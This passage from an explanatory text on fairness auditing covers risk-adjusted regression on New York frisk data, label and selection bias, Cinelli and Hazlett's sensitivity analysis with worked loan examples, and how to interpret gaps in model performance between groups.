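where θ is zero for white pedestrians and has a separate value for each other group. The function h allows the effect of risk to be curved. If θ is positive for a group, officers frisk its members more often than white pedestrians with the same risk.

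This method counts a feature only to the extent that it predicts risk. If the bank's auditor had data on payment history, those data would predict default and so explain the gap in approvals. A diploma that does not predict job performance would not explain a gap in hiring. The first step includes the group attribute because omitting it can distort the risk estimates, as it did in the cancer and lending models.

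Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table shows the odds of being frisked relative to white pedestrians.

| Controls | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
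| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk made the disparity larger than it was without any controls. Stopped white pedestrians had an average estimated risk of 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians, so officers would have frisked white pedestrians more often if they had considered only risk. The kitchen-sink regression gave a much smaller disparity because it controlled for features such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but hardly predicted weapons.

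Jung and colleagues supported this explanation with a simulation in which decisions depended on the recorded features but not on race. Because those features were poorly matched to risk, the true risk-adjusted odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians. The kitchen-sink regression showed almost no disparity, while the estimates from risk-adjusted regression were very close to the true values.

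For the third step, they assumed a hidden yes-or-no factor that could as much as triple both the odds of being frisked and the odds of carrying a weapon, and that could be more common in one racial group than another. Under this assumption, Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of being frisked than equally risky white pedestrians. To check that tripling was a generous enough limit, they deleted 20 recorded reasons for a stop from the simulated data, and the resulting range of estimates still included the true disparity. But factors that officers noticed but didn't record may have mattered more than those 20 reasons.

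The later supplement replaces this step with a simpler one that needs only one number, ε, the average difference between people's estimated and true risk. For any chosen ε, an algorithm finds the largest and smallest disparities consistent with the estimated average risk among the people officers frisked in each group. In the New York data, the average risk was below 3% in every group, so even an average error of one percentage point would be large.

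### When the objective is unclear

Frisks suit this method unusually well because they have one main purpose and officers record whether they find a weapon. If a weapon near a school matters more than one elsewhere, the probability of finding a weapon no longer measures the value of a frisk. The auditor can add location as a control, as in the table's last row, but this may bring back some included-variable bias. The fall from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians could reflect a legitimate policy or a hidden disparity.

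In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note that models for hiring and university admissions typically learn from past human evaluations, because the true quality of applicants is hard to observe. Bias in those evaluations, called label bias, would also affect risk-adjusted regression. Suppose Duke Power's supervisors gave employees with diplomas higher ratings for the same work. The first step of the regression would then treat a diploma as a real qualification, and the second step would hide the effect of the diploma requirement.

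Selective labels also bias risk estimates. If officers frisk pedestrians who give suspicious answers, a model trained on those frisked will overestimate the risk of those who were not. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, avoided a similar problem by using the nearly random assignment of defendants to judges in New York City. Very lenient judges release almost everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to the average for all defendants. This made it possible to estimate the average risk in each racial group without recording everything the judges knew. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was due to disparate impact. Few organisations assign cases randomly, so most auditors cannot use this method.

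A single risk-adjusted figure can also hide differences within a group. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which group fared worse therefore depends on how the auditor averages over risk levels.

Another approach compares the actual disparity with the disparity that would remain under a statistically optimised policy. New York's officers frisked even the lowest-risk pedestrians more than 40% of the time, so a policy focused on high-risk people could have found as many weapons with far fewer frisks. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, which analyses about 1.5 million police stops in California, concludes that this comparison and risk adjustment each have strengths and weaknesses that depend on the context.

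### How strong would a missing variable have to be?

An auditor who cannot measure a variable can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, rewrote the formula for omitted-variable bias so that it uses only two unknown quantities, both between 0 and 1:

- R²_y is the share of the remaining variation in the decisions that the missing variable explains, after accounting for the group attribute and the controls.
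- R²_g is the share of the remaining variation in the group attribute that it explains, after accounting for the controls.

These shares are called partial R² values. The size of the bias is

|bias| = SE × √(df × R²_y × R²_g / (1 − R²_g)),

where SE is the standard error of the group coefficient and df is the number of records minus the number of estimated coefficients. Unlike the original formula, this one does not depend on the missing variable's units, and it can cover several missing variables at once. It also holds whether or not the coefficient has a causal meaning, which is useful here because it is hard to define the causal effect of someone's race.

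In the bank example, the regression without payment history has a standard error of 0.0192 and 1,998 degrees of freedom. Payment history explains 27% of the remaining variation in approvals and 4.8% of the variation in group membership. The bias is therefore

0.0192 × √(1998 × 0.27 × 0.048 / 0.952) = 0.10,

which is the whole of the apparent discrimination.

An auditor without the data would not know those two percentages. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore propose reporting a robustness value. If a missing variable explains this share of the remaining variation in both the decisions and the group attribute, it reduces the coefficient to zero. The calculation needs only the t-statistic and the degrees of freedom:

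f = |t| / √df

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²).

The bank's coefficient has a t-statistic of 5.2, so f = 5.2/44.7 = 0.116 and the robustness value is 0.11. A missing variable that explains 11% of the residual variance in both group membership and the outcome would eliminate the gap, while one that explains less than 11% of both could not. A variable that explains only about 7% of both would make the gap statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

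Payment history explains well over 11% of the variation in approvals but well under 11% of the variation in group membership, and it still eliminates the gap. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the problem just by arguing that no missing variable could explain as much as 11% of the variation in group membership. Cinelli and Hazlett recommend also reporting an extreme case, in which the missing variable explains all the remaining variation in the decisions. In the bank example, that variable would need to explain only 1.3% of the variation in group membership to eliminate the gap.

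A larger sample does not help either. With 20,000 applications and the same approval rates, the t-statistic would rise to about 16, but the robustness value would stay at 11%.

The formula cannot show whether a variable of the required strength exists. Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate this with a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. On a scale from 0 to 1, injured people scored 0.097 higher in support for peace. A critic might suspect that people in village centres were both more likely to be injured and more in favour of peace. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the score by about 0.4 to explain the result. Someone who knows these small, fairly uniform villages can judge whether that is believable.

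Researchers can also compare a missing variable with a recorded one, for instance by arguing that payment history is no more closely related to group membership than income is. Informal comparisons like this can mislead, because omitting a variable can distort how important the recorded ones appear. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore derived formal bounds for such comparisons.

Of 64 political science articles from 2017 that tried to identify causes without an experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. *Sensemakr* (Hazlett, 2024) describes free software that calculates the robustness value and the bounds.

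The original method applies to linear regression. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended it to estimates that use machine learning to adjust for the controls. Their theory covers average treatment effects, among other quantities. It again requires only a judgement about the most that the missing variables could explain, and it provides confidence intervals for the resulting bounds. A flexible model can capture curved effects and interactions among the recorded controls, but it cannot measure how much the unrecorded ones matter.

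None of these bounds corrects for included-variable bias. In the Duke Power model, the regression that controls for diplomas gives a coefficient of zero and a robustness value of zero, despite the 20-point gap in promotion rates.

Cinelli and Hazlett's method is also a poor fit for risk-adjusted regression, as Jung and colleagues explain in their supplement. It shows what would happen if the auditor added people's true risk to a regression that already includes their estimated risk, but the auditor wants to replace the estimate with the true risk. Adding and replacing give the same answer only if the estimated risk is unrelated to the decisions once true risk and group are known. That is unlikely if officers give too much weight to furtive movements, so Jung and colleagues use ε instead.

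### What a gap in performance means

Auditors often compare a predictive model's accuracy or error rates between groups, a method called disaggregated evaluation. A gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not identify the cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model, trained on unlimited and representative data, generally performs differently across groups that differ in their features or outcomes.

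Suppose a test divides patients into two types. In both group A and group B, low-risk patients have a 10% chance of a disease and uncertain ones have a 40% chance. The most accurate prediction for everyone is "no disease", which is right for 90% of low-risk patients and 60% of uncertain ones. If 80% of group A but only 40% of group B are low-risk, the accuracy is 84% in A and 72% in B. No other use of the test would be more accurate for either group.

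Error rates can differ for the same reason, as in the toy admissions model, where a calibrated prediction led to very different true-positive rates across groups. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) calls this "the disparate impact of uncertainty" and finds that it tends to grow as predictions get less precise. Deleting a useful feature can therefore widen a gap in error rates even if the model does not use group membership.

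Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether a particular difference between the groups accounts for the gap. The auditor reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of some variable, then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance in that group. If A and B are the same size, overall accuracy in the example above is 78%. Reweighting the population so that 40% of patients are low-risk gives 72%, the same as in B, so the mix of patients explains the gap.

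The result is different in the exam example, where the model omits bus reliability. The squared error is 2.00 for students who travel by bus and 1.10 overall. Entrance scores have the same distribution in both groups, so reweighting by them leaves the gap of 0.90 unchanged. The auditor then knows that the entrance score does not account for the gap, but not whether the cause is a missing feature, worse labels or less predictable results.

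Which variable to adjust for depends on how the groups differ. The table applies to yes-or-no outcomes and to models that predict as well as their inputs allow.

| How the groups differ | Adjustment that explains the gap, model without the group attribute | Adjustment that explains the gap, model with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of features, but the same risk for people with the same features | Features or predicted risk | Features or predicted risk |
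| Different rates of the outcome, but the same mix of features among people with the same outcome | Outcome | Predicted risk |
| Different risk for people with the same features, for other reasons | None of these | Predicted risk |

Pfohl and colleagues tested this by comparing racial and ethnic groups in American census data. When the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in the recorded features explained much of the variation in performance between groups. Those differences generally did not explain the variation when the model predicted who had public health insurance, and adding race and ethnicity improved those predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that the recorded features leave out something that differs between groups and affects insurance coverage.

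Adjustment can also hide a model's flaws. If the groups differ only in their mix of features, adjusting for those features explains the gap for any model that ignores group, even an inaccurate one. The auditor could then mistake the effects of poor training for a difference between patients. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the adjusted results alongside the unadjusted ones. An explained gap may still be unjust, as the diploma rule explained the gap in promotions without justifying it.

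Neither kind of result is reliable if people are missing from the records in a way that depends on both group and outcome. Suppose 10% of each group has a disease, but half of the sick people in B are never diagnosed and never enter the data. Only about 5% of B's records then show the disease. A model that fits these records perfectly underestimates B's risk by almost half, yet it will appear well calibrated in an audit that uses the same records. Detecting the error requires outside evidence about who is missing, such as a survey that tests people whether or not they have seen a doctor.
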